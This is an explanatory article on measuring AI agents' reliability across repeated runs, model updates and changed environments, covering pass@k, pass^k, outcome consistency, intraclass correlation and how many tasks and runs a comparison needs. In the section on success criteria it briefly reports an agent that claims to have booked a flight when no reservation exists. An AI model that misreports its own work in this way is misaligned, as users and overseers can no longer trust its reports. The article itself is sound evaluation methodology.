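# Robustness metrics for AI agents: measuring variation across repeated runs, model versions and changed environments

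## Agents, runs and three kinds of variation

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as querying databases, editing files, clicking through web pages or running code. It reads the results and continues until it finishes or its budget runs out. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and do office work. An agent that gets the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, and its results can also shift when a developer replaces the underlying model or when the software around it changes. Robustness metrics measure this variation. Engineers calculate them by running an agent many times, under the same or deliberately altered conditions, and comparing the results.

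### What an agent is

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading developers still disagree. OpenAI stresses that an agent works independently for its user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It has no memory from one call to the next and no means of acting (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*). The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or sometimes the harness, supplies both. It contains the standing instructions (the prompt), the tool definitions, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, and the rules for how much of the earlier conversation the model sees again. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides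 one turn of the loop into five steps. The agent takes an observation from its environment, retrieves relevant information from its memory, proposes an action, checks it against the rules and the tool's required format, and executes it. The result changes the environment and the memory, and the next turn starts from that changed state.

An agent is a model plus a scaffold. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a database, a web page, a file system or the underlying machine. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent, and the two can perform very differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds on the same 500 programming tasks. The model solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other.

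### From a run to a success rate

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. On 20 November a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks for her $60 back. The shop refunds purchases up to 30 days old. The agent has to confirm who she is, find the order, compare the purchase date with today's date, issue the refund and send a confirmation.

This request, together with a definition of success, is a task. One complete attempt at it is a run (some authors write "trial"). The full record of a run is its trajectory, which Bjarnason and colleagues write as

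τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the opening text (instructions and request), G_k is what the model generates at step k, R_k is what the environment returns, and ⊕ means joining end to end. In scaffolds of this type, the model rereads everything so far before each new step, so an early difference remains in its input for the rest of the run. If the refund agent searches by email address in one run and finds two orders, but searches by order number in another and finds one, the two runs continue from different text and may never converge.

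Success normally depends on the outcome, meaning the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. The refund agent can fail the same way, by confirming a refund without sending the money.

A benchmark is a collection of such tasks with a grader that marks each run as a success or a failure. Suppose it has N tasks. Run the agent once on each, and the fraction it solves is the success rate for that pass. Repeat the whole thing m times, let c_i be the number of successes on task i, and the average is

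pass@1 = (1/N) Σ c_i/m

which estimates the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same requests each time. Two refund agents, each tested on 100 different requests, could both have a pass@1 of 90%. One might handle 90 of the requests correctly every time and get the other ten wrong every time, while the other has a 90% chance of handling each request correctly. If both were tested again, the first would fail on the same ten requests and the second on a mostly new set, with an average of only one request that it got wrong both times. The shop can send the first agent's ten bad requests to a human, but it can't do this for the second agent because nobody knows in advance which requests will go wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of researchers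 addressed to the US standards agency, makes this contrast central to its case against relying on accuracy alone.

Four benchmarks come up again and again in the research:

- SWE-bench Verified gives an agent real bug reports and requests from popular Python projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others.
- Tau-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy.
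- GAIA asks questions that have one short factual answer but usually take web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning to settle.
- Terminal-Bench sets technical jobs at the command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.

Tau-bench is the closest to the refund example. The Princeton group checked its transcripts for broken rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

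### Same request, different result

The lamp request can go differently for three separate reasons.

Run-to-run variation is a difference in what the agent does when the shop has changed nothing. For example, the agent might make a requested payment at ten o'clock, then refuse an identical request at eleven or pay the wrong amount.

Version variation appears when the model changes. The provider releases an update, and the new model requires a photograph of the broken lamp, though the shop's policy does not. The shop may not know that anything has changed. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that a provider can alter a model's behaviour without replacing it, through a configuration change, a software bug or quantisation (storing the model's numbers at lower precision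 to save money). Evaluators may have trouble detecting such changes from overall scores.

Environment variation appears when the agent stays the same but its surroundings change. After a software upgrade, the shop's database returns the purchase date as 03/11/2026 instead of 2026-11-03. The agent reads this as 11 March, concludes that the 30 days are long over, and refuses. The task is still solvable, because the same record lists a delivery on 16/11/2026, from which a careful clerk could work out that the day comes first. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count changed date formats, reordered data fields and renamed parameters among the alterations that leave the meaning of a task intact.

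In practice, these are hard to separate because run-to-run variation is present in every comparison. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on the lamp request in 70% of runs, both before and after a model update that made no difference. An engineer who tries it once before and once after has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing a success followed by a failure, and would naturally blame the update. The engineer is equally likely to see a failure followed by a success, which would look like an improvement. Anthropic describes the same problem in teams without systematic tests, who cannot distinguish a real deterioration from noise. Measuring the effect of an update or a new date format therefore first requires knowing how much the agent varies when nothing changes.

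### Temperature and seeds

Why would an unchanged agent vary at all? Much of the answer lies in how a language model writes. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a raw score z for every possible token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

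p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

If the top-scoring token leads the runner-up by one point of raw score, it is about 2.7 times as probable at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 it is about 150 times as probable, and the runner-up hardly ever appears. At zero the model always takes the top-scoring token, but runs can still differ because the hardware and the way the provider groups requests affect the arithmetic. A low temperature can also reduce accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and only 20.4% at zero, in the same scaffold.

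A program generates random draws with a formula that starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. When a model is trained, the seed can determine the network's starting weights. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, the seed can also determine which actions the program tries early on. Two seeds therefore produce two different trained models, one of which may be much worse.

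A hosted model runs on a provider's machines and answers requests over the internet. Its weights stay the same between runs, and the researcher simply sends the request again. In papers on agents, results over "five seeds" usually means results over five repeat runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) caution in a footnote to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that even a researcher with full control of the hardware cannot always make a seed reproduce a result. The customer of a hosted service has far less control.

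This difference matters in practice because a developer who trains ten models can ship only the best one, while every run of a company's refund agent, good or bad, affects a customer.

### What reinforcement learning found first

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, had problems with variation between repeated runs years before agents built on language models did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the random seed. They then split the results into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a probability of 0.0016 for a gap that large arising by chance. If a paper had shown the two curves under different names, readers would have concluded that one algorithm was better.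 According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers had also reported only their best few runs.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a single split can show that the danger exists but not how large it is. To measure its size, Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a laboratory with only a few runs would have published. The published scores were well above or below what the algorithms typically achieved, and one pair of algorithms had probably been ranked in the wrong order. Estimating the median score precisely took roughly 50 to 100 runs, while most papers on that benchmark had used three or five.

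Results still vary between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed. They also object to the usual practice of reporting such results with a standard error or a confidence interval, which expresses how uncertain the average is. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, even though the runs still vary as much as before. After 10,000 test runs, the shop would know its agent's average success rate very precisely but still couldn't be sure that the next customer would get her refund.

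### The single-run habit

Bjarnason and colleagues trace the scoring method for agents to earlier tests of code-writing models and find that most researchers run an agent once per task, then report the result as pass@1. The practice extends to model releases and public leaderboards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a single run as one draw from the agent's possible results.

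A single run can be badly misleading. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run of a long office task and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs of the same task and 0.70 on its third. Comparing only the first runs would put Qwen far ahead, while comparing only the third runs would reverse the ranking. That is one task, chosen to illustrate the point. In a broader test, Wiedmann and colleagues ran 432 configurations of a coding agent five times on each of four scientific tasks, using models from the Qwen3.5 family. In 42% of cases, the five runs differed even in whether the agent submitted an answer before time ran out.

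Seeds in the older sense matter again when researchers train the agent itself with reinforcement learning. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws two of its authors' earlier claims, which did not hold up when training was repeated. The paper also estimates how often a single training run would point in the wrong direction, given the run-to-run variation it measured and an improvement of the size that papers in the field typically report. The result was "close to a coin flip". The paper measured that variation in only one domain, so the estimate applies to settings about as noisy as that one.

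Most of this literature compares agents with one another. A shop owner instead has to decide whether to let a particular agent issue refunds, and with how much supervision. The Princeton group argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone. Anthropic similarly advises makers of customer-facing agents to look at pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. But the shop's requests differ from the benchmark's, its database will change in ways that no tester tried, and the provider will replace the model. What can someone deciding whether to deploy an agent learn from a measure of its variation?

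## Scores for repeated runs of the same task

Suppose the shop is choosing between two refund agents, A and B. It runs each agent ten times on the same ten requests and resets its test database after every run. Each agent succeeds in 60 of its 100 runs, for a pass@1 of 60%. But agent A handles six of the requests correctly every time and fails the other four every time, while agent B handles every request correctly in six of its ten runs.

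Several scores tell the two apart. These need only a record of which runs succeeded:

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 60% | 99.5% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 7.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | 1 | 0 |

### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It comes from research on code-writing models, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks. It suits work that nobody checks, such as issuing refunds, where a correct result on another run doesn't help a customer whose money went to the wrong card.

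If a task has success probability p and the runs are independent, at least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and all of them succeed with probability p^k. A tester doesn't know p, only that c runs out of n succeeded. The standard estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. On each of B's tasks there are 210 ways to choose four runs from the ten. Fifteen of those groups contain only successes, which gives a pass^4 of 15/210, or 7.1%. Just one group contains only failures, so pass@4 is 209/210. For A, six tasks contribute 100% and four contribute nothing, and both scores stay at 60% whatever the value of k.

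When k equals n, pass^k is the share of tasks the agent solved in every run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it in this form and sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never. Agent A has six tasks in "always", none in "sometimes" and four in "never", while agent B has all ten in "sometimes". These categories are easy to read, but a task's category can change with the number of runs. A task with a 95% success rate has a 77% chance of being classed as "always solved" after five runs, but only a 36% chance after twenty.

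Pass@k and pass^k can rank agents very differently. On the benchmark from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which has 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each, the model Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 94%, but a pass^20 of only 18%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, used the same benchmark to compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the average success rate but barely changed pass@20, because it mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

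### Tau-bench, where pass^k began

In *τ-bench*, which the company Sierra published in June 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k because customer-service agents have to behave consistently across millions of conversations, and pass@k doesn't measure consistency. The request and the database were the same in every run of a task, but the simulated customer worded things differently each time. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore includes some variation in what the agent is told as well as in what it does. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average but had a pass^8 below 25%.

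Those figures are out of date. Sierra reports that frontier models now routinely pass 80% of tasks in the older domains at the first attempt, and that Anthropic has adopted pass^k in the documents it publishes with its models. In June 2025 Sierra released a version of the benchmark in which the agent has to guide a customer who also takes actions, and in March 2026 it added voice conversations and a banking domain with 698 internal documents to search. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, GPT-5.2, the best model when the banking domain launched, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%.

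*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, has a coding agent build a customer-service agent from a company's scattered records, then tests the resulting agent on simulated customers. The best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of these tests, compared with 82.2% for a reference solution by experts.

The original benchmark also had faults that affect repeated-run scores. When Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated it into Japanese for *J-tau*, they found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so an otherwise consistent agent could look erratic because success depended on whether it happened to pick the card in the answer key.

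Yano and colleagues found a second fault, in how tau-bench chose which runs to count. It treated empty or malformed replies as technical errors and left those runs out of the average if retries didn't help. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way, but 28.7% when these kinds of replies counted as failures. The difference was small for strong models.

### Ways to get pass^k wrong

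It's tempting to take an agent's average success rate and raise it to the power k. For A this gives 0.6⁴, or 13%, when the true figure is 60%. The shortcut works only if every task is equally hard for the agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result: if runs share some condition, such as the difficulty of the task, then

pass^k = E[p^k] ≥ (E[p])^k

where E is the average over that condition. GPT-4o's early retail result shows how large the gap can be, since 0.61⁸ is about 2% and the measured pass^8 was more than ten times that. With pass@k the error goes the other way. The shortcut gives A a pass@4 of 97%, although four of its tasks are hopeless however often it tries.

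The shortcut does give the chance that an agent correctly serves several customers whose requests are drawn at random from the ten. For four customers, that chance is 13% for both A and B. Pass^k instead measures success on repeats of the same request, though people often misread it as success across different customers. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and describes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

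The 2.2% estimate is also imprecise. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, eight runs of the same task all succeed with probability 0.8⁸, about 17%. With ten runs and k = 8, the estimate for one task can take only four values: 0% for seven successes or fewer, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine, and 100% for ten. These estimates average about 17% over many repetitions of the whole experiment, but a single one gives very little information about the true probability.

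B's 7.1% needs the same caution. An agent with a true success rate of 60% on every task has a pass^4 of 13%, but its counts would normally scatter around six, and the occasional eight or nine would pull the average up. B's record of exactly six successes on all ten tasks is tidier than chance would produce. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the estimate for one task:

Var = Σ_{r=1}^{k} [C(k, r) · C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k)] · (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

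The term in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs share r runs. With p = 0.6, n = 10 and k = 4, the standard error is 16 percentage points for one task and about 5 for the average of ten tasks. An agent whose true value is 13% could therefore easily score 7.1%.

Calculating (c/n)^k for each task generally gives too high a result, because it in effect lets the same successful run count more than once among the k runs. It happens to give 13% for B, but for an agent with a true success rate of 60%, ten runs and k = 4, it gives 18% on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses this calculation and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs.

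All of these formulas assume that no run affects another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Without a reset, a refund agent would start its second run with the customer already refunded. Each run must also be a separate attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows the error that results when software enters the tests of a single program into the formula as if they were separate attempts. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976 and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.0, though both pass 40% of their tests and each agent made only one attempt.

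### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score that ignores whether an agent is good and records only whether it does the same thing each time. They define outcome consistency as

C_out = (1/N) Σ (2p̂_i − 1)²

where p̂_i is the observed success rate on task i. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. B's tasks all score (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

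This score measures how often two runs of the same task agree. If each run succeeds with probability p, the two runs both succeed or both fail with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that probability and subtracting 1 gives the score, (2p − 1)². Two runs of B agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two tosses of a fair coin.

Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, a web page from the same group, gives an earlier version of this formula, which divides the variance between runs by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at that success rate. When each result is either 0 or 1, the observed variance always equals or slightly exceeds that maximum. The earlier formula therefore gives a task a score of 1 if all its runs have the same result and 0 otherwise, so nine successes in ten runs get the same score as five. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the preprint's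 calculation, and the conference version uses the corrected formula above.

The corrected score still comes out too high when there are few runs. With K runs per task, its average value is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent that succeeds or fails at random should score 0, but with five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, it scores 0.2 on average. This happens because the formula in effect compares every run with every run, including itself, and each run's result always matches itself. The excess is largest for the most erratic agents and zero for perfectly consistent ones, so it narrows the gap between their scores.

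Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, avoid this by comparing only different runs. They choose a function that rates the similarity of two results from 0 to 1 and average it over all pairs of different runs. This kind of average is called a U-statistic. The standard estimates of pass@k and pass^k are also U-statistics, built on groups of k runs. For B, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs on each task agree, which gives −0.07 instead of 0.04 when rescaled as before. The negative value means only that the runs happened to agree slightly less often than coin tosses would. An estimate that is right on average has to allow such values.

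The similarity function can also compare the content of answers, so an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time can score higher than one that gives ten different wrong answers. Raj and colleagues propose a significance test for whether an agent is perfectly consistent. The test seems unnecessary, because if perfect consistency means that every pair of runs matches, a single mismatch disproves it.

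An agent that always fails gets an outcome consistency score of 1, the maximum, so the score can only be interpreted alongside the success rate. Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with an average success rate of μ cannot score below (2μ − 1)², which is 0.81 when μ is 95%. Part of any rise in outcome consistency from one model to the next may therefore come from higher accuracy.

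### Intraclass correlation

ICC comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply it to agents, with tasks in place of patients:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance in success rate between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. A gets the same result every time it runs a given task, so σ_w² is zero and ICC is 1. B has the same success rate on every task, so σ_b² and ICC are both zero.

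For results that are only success or failure, ICC and outcome consistency are close relatives. If V is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks and μ is the overall success rate,

ICC = 1 − V / (μ(1 − μ))

C_out = 1 − V / 0.25

ICC and outcome consistency are equal when μ is 50%. Unlike outcome consistency, ICC adjusts for accuracy, which makes it sensitive to the choice of tasks. For example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time on each easy request and 10% of the time on each hard one, both scores are 0.64 on a test with equal numbers of each. If the hard requests are removed, ICC drops to 0 even though the agent is as steady as before, while outcome consistency stays at 0.64.

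Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They still borrow a scale from clinical research on which an ICC below 0.5 is "poor" and 0.75 or more is "good", and they advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if ICC rises too. Following that rule could mean distrusting a real improvement. If the shop replaced B with an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every request, it would have a far better agent, but ICC would stay at 0. If the new agent never failed, there would be no variance of either kind, and ICC would be undefined (0 divided by 0).

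Running each task only a few times also inflates this score. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate σ_b² from the observed success rate on each task, and those rates differ partly by chance. An agent with the same chance of success on every task should have an ICC of 0, but with T runs per task their formula gives about 1/(T + 1), or 0.17 for five runs. They ran most of their own agents 64 times per question, where the error is under 0.02.

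### Comparing the steps an agent takes

Two successful runs can take different routes. Suppose agent B handles the lamp request three times:

- Run 1: look up the order, check the policy, issue the refund, send the email.
- Run 2: check the policy, look up the order, issue the refund, send the email.
- Run 3: look up the order, issue the refund, send the email.

Rabanser and colleagues compare such trajectories in two ways. One ignores order and looks at how often each kind of action occurs. If P and Q are the action frequencies in two runs and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

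JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 when the runs have no action in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs. The other way uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Again the score is 1 minus the average.

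Runs 1 and 2 contain the same four actions, so they get 1 for frequency. Swapping two steps takes two edits out of four, which gives 0.5 for order. Runs 1 and 3 get 0.86 for frequency and 0.75 for order, because dropping a step takes only one edit. Rabanser and colleagues average the two scores, getting 0.75 for the harmless swap and 0.81 for the run that paid out money without checking the policy. The version on Princeton HAL's web page takes the square root of the divergence first, which lowers the second figure to 0.69 and reverses the ranking. Neither version accounts for how much each difference matters.

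Both versions also compare only the type of action, so a refund of $60 and a refund of $600 count as the same step. This matters because agents seem to vary more in the details than in the sequence. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), average consistency was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for their inputs, such as search terms and dates. Some of that variation is only in wording. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a measure that is zero when two runs differ in phrasing but mean the same. The measure relies on a language model trained to detect contradictions, so it can be no more accurate than that model.

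Raj and colleagues use a weighted edit distance that counts late edits more heavily. An agent often explores at the start of a task, and they consider differences near the end more worrying. The weighting helps identify an agent whose runs still differ when it should be finishing. It wouldn't help much with run 3, which is missing the second step.

Their larger contribution is a way to compare two sets of trajectories, for example before and after someone rewords the instructions. It uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, and a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

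MMD² = E[k(τ, τ′)] + E[k(σ, σ′)] − 2E[k(τ, σ)]

τ and τ′ are runs under the original conditions, and σ and σ′ are runs under the changed ones. The calculation accounts for the agent's ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the runs within each set have an average similarity of 0.7. If the average similarity across the sets is also 0.7, the result is 0, meaning the rewording had no measured effect even though the runs vary a good deal. If it is only 0.5, the result is 0.4.

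MMD² is a proper squared distance only if the similarity function, or kernel, is positive definite, which guarantees that the true value cannot be negative. Raj and colleagues explain that the obvious way to turn edit distance into a similarity, exp(−λd), isn't guaranteed to be positive definite. They instead use a global alignment kernel, which adds up the scores of all possible ways to line up two sequences, whereas edit distance uses only the alignment with the fewest edits. They describe the two trajectory scores of Rabanser and colleagues as special cases of their framework, though by their own argument the edit-distance score has to change to fit.

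Variation in trajectories may be harmless or even useful. Tau-bench grades only the final database and what the agent told the customer, so an agent can look things up in any order. Rabanser and colleagues note that varied steps make an agent harder to audit, but that an agent with several routes to a solution may cope better when one is blocked. They suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where that flexibility is useful.

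### Cost and time

Resource consistency measures whether repeated runs cost about the same. For each resource r, such as money, time or the number of tool calls, the coefficient of variation CV_r is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. The score is

C_res = exp(−average of CV_r)

If B's runs cost 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, and its other resources vary in the same proportion, the score is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. This variation matters to a shop that budgets 10 cents a request. But the score measures variation relative to the average, so an agent that costs $10 a run with a standard deviation of $5 also gets 0.61.

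Dividing the standard deviation by the mean exaggerates small differences when the mean is close to zero. Princeton HAL's list of six resources includes the number of errors. If ten runs are identical except that a tool returns an error in one of them, the mean number of errors is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the coefficient of variation is 3. The coefficients for the other five resources are zero, so the average is 0.5, which lowers the score from 1 to about 0.6.

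The choice of runs can also affect the score. In their paper, Rabanser and colleagues say they use only successful runs, so that runs that fail early and use few resources don't distort the result. But according to the group's web page, the score doesn't depend on the outcome. The choice could matter a lot for B but hardly matters for A, because each of A's tasks has only one kind of outcome.

Rabanser and colleagues combine outcome, trajectory and resource consistency into one score, weighting each equally. A refund agent that answers every customer with the same one-line apology and does nothing else scores almost 1 on all three if the calculation includes failed runs.

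## How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

Agents A and B both scored 60% in the shop's test of ten requests with ten runs each. The shop wants to know how close that score is to the success rate on all the refund requests it might receive. The standard error measures this as the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when only chance separates them. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate is a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

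If the shop treats each agent's 100 runs as independent, the standard error for both agents is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. That is correct for B if each run has an independent 60% chance of success. But A always gets the same result when it repeats a request, so its 100 runs provide only as much information as ten independent runs, and its standard error is √(0.24/10), or 15.5 points.

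### The variance of an average score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general formula that most later work starts from. It treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set, and it uses the same two variances as ICC: σ_b² between tasks and σ_w² between runs of the same task.

Averaging T runs of the same task divides σ_w² by T. It does nothing to σ_b², because all T runs share the same task. Averaging over n tasks then divides everything by n:

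Var(score) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. When each run either succeeds or fails, the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate, so μ and the ICC together determine both. The formula assumes that runs of a task share only the task itself, so it omits variation from hardware if every run uses the same machine.

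### Same tasks or new tasks

Suppose the shop now tests an agent on 100 requests with ten runs each, and finds an average of 60% and an ICC of 0.7. Then σ_b² is 0.168 and σ_w² is 0.072. The right standard error depends on what the shop wants to know:

| Question | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Would these 100 requests give the same score again? | √(0.072/1,000) | 0.8 points |
| Would the score hold on new requests of this kind? | √(0.168/100 + 0.072/1,000) | 4.2 points |
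| Neither (all 1,000 runs treated as independent) | √(0.24/1,000) | 1.5 points |

Pooling the runs understates the standard error for new requests by a factor of 2.7 and overstates it for the same requests by a factor of nearly 2. The design effect, 1 + (T − 1) × ICC, is 7.3 here, so the 1,000 runs provide as much information about new requests as 137 independent runs would.

Errors of the same size occur in real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

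Mustahsan and colleagues present both the pooled formula and the decomposition that contradicts it, but their reported intervals match the decomposition. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, they report 22.7% ± 8.7 points, whereas the pooled formula would give ± 1.4 points.

The 4.2 points apply to the new requests the shop cares about only if its 100 test requests are a random sample of real ones. Public benchmarks are rarely random samples. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the newest problems from one website, and they call the idea that these were drawn from a larger population an idealisation. A shop that relies on a public benchmark therefore has additional uncertainty that the formulas here don't cover.

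Published figures for run-to-run variation usually come from repeated runs on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues made repeated passes over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between scores. Each pass runs every task once (T = 1), so the within-task variance σ_w² must be about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had that standard deviation and an average score of 34.4%. Its total variance was therefore about 0.23, half of it within tasks, which gives an ICC of about 0.5. As an estimate of performance on new tasks of the same kind, its score would have a standard error of 2.1 points after one pass and 1.6 after ten.

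The standard deviation of 1.5 points is a rough estimate. With ten passes, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 1.0 to 2.7 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends calculating run-to-run variation from the results on each task, which is more accurate than comparing a few overall scores.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If the shop can do B runs in total, then nT = B and the variance becomes σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B. Only the between-task term depends on how the shop divides the runs, and it shrinks as n grows. The best plan for estimating an average is therefore one run on each of as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten. One run on each of 400 tasks would give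 a standard error almost half lower than the 100-task plan.

Repeats can remove only the within-task term, so even unlimited repeats divide the variance by at most 1/ICC. At an ICC of 0.7, the confidence interval narrows by at most 16%. On single-answer programming problems at a low temperature, Zhou and colleagues measured a median limit of 14%, and 23% for the model that gained most. Mustahsan and colleagues found an ICC of 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, which implies a higher limit of 45%.

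New tasks cost money too, because someone has to write them and check the answers. If a new task costs c_task and a run costs c_run, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per task is

T* = √(σ_w² c_task / (σ_b² c_run))

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, or about $3,900 each. With runs at $10 and an ICC of 0.7, the best number of runs per task is 13 for tasks at that price, and one for tasks that cost no more than a run. Zhou and colleagues say that repeats become worthwhile when a task costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, but that is where T*, the calculated best number of runs, passes 1. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run is worthwhile only when a task costs about seven times as much as a run.

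Consistency scores require repeated runs, whatever the runs cost. In a single pass, agents A and B would each succeed on about six of the ten requests, so the results would not distinguish them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator who has seen only that run cannot know that the others would agree. Outcome consistency and ICC require at least two runs per task, and pass^k requires at least k.

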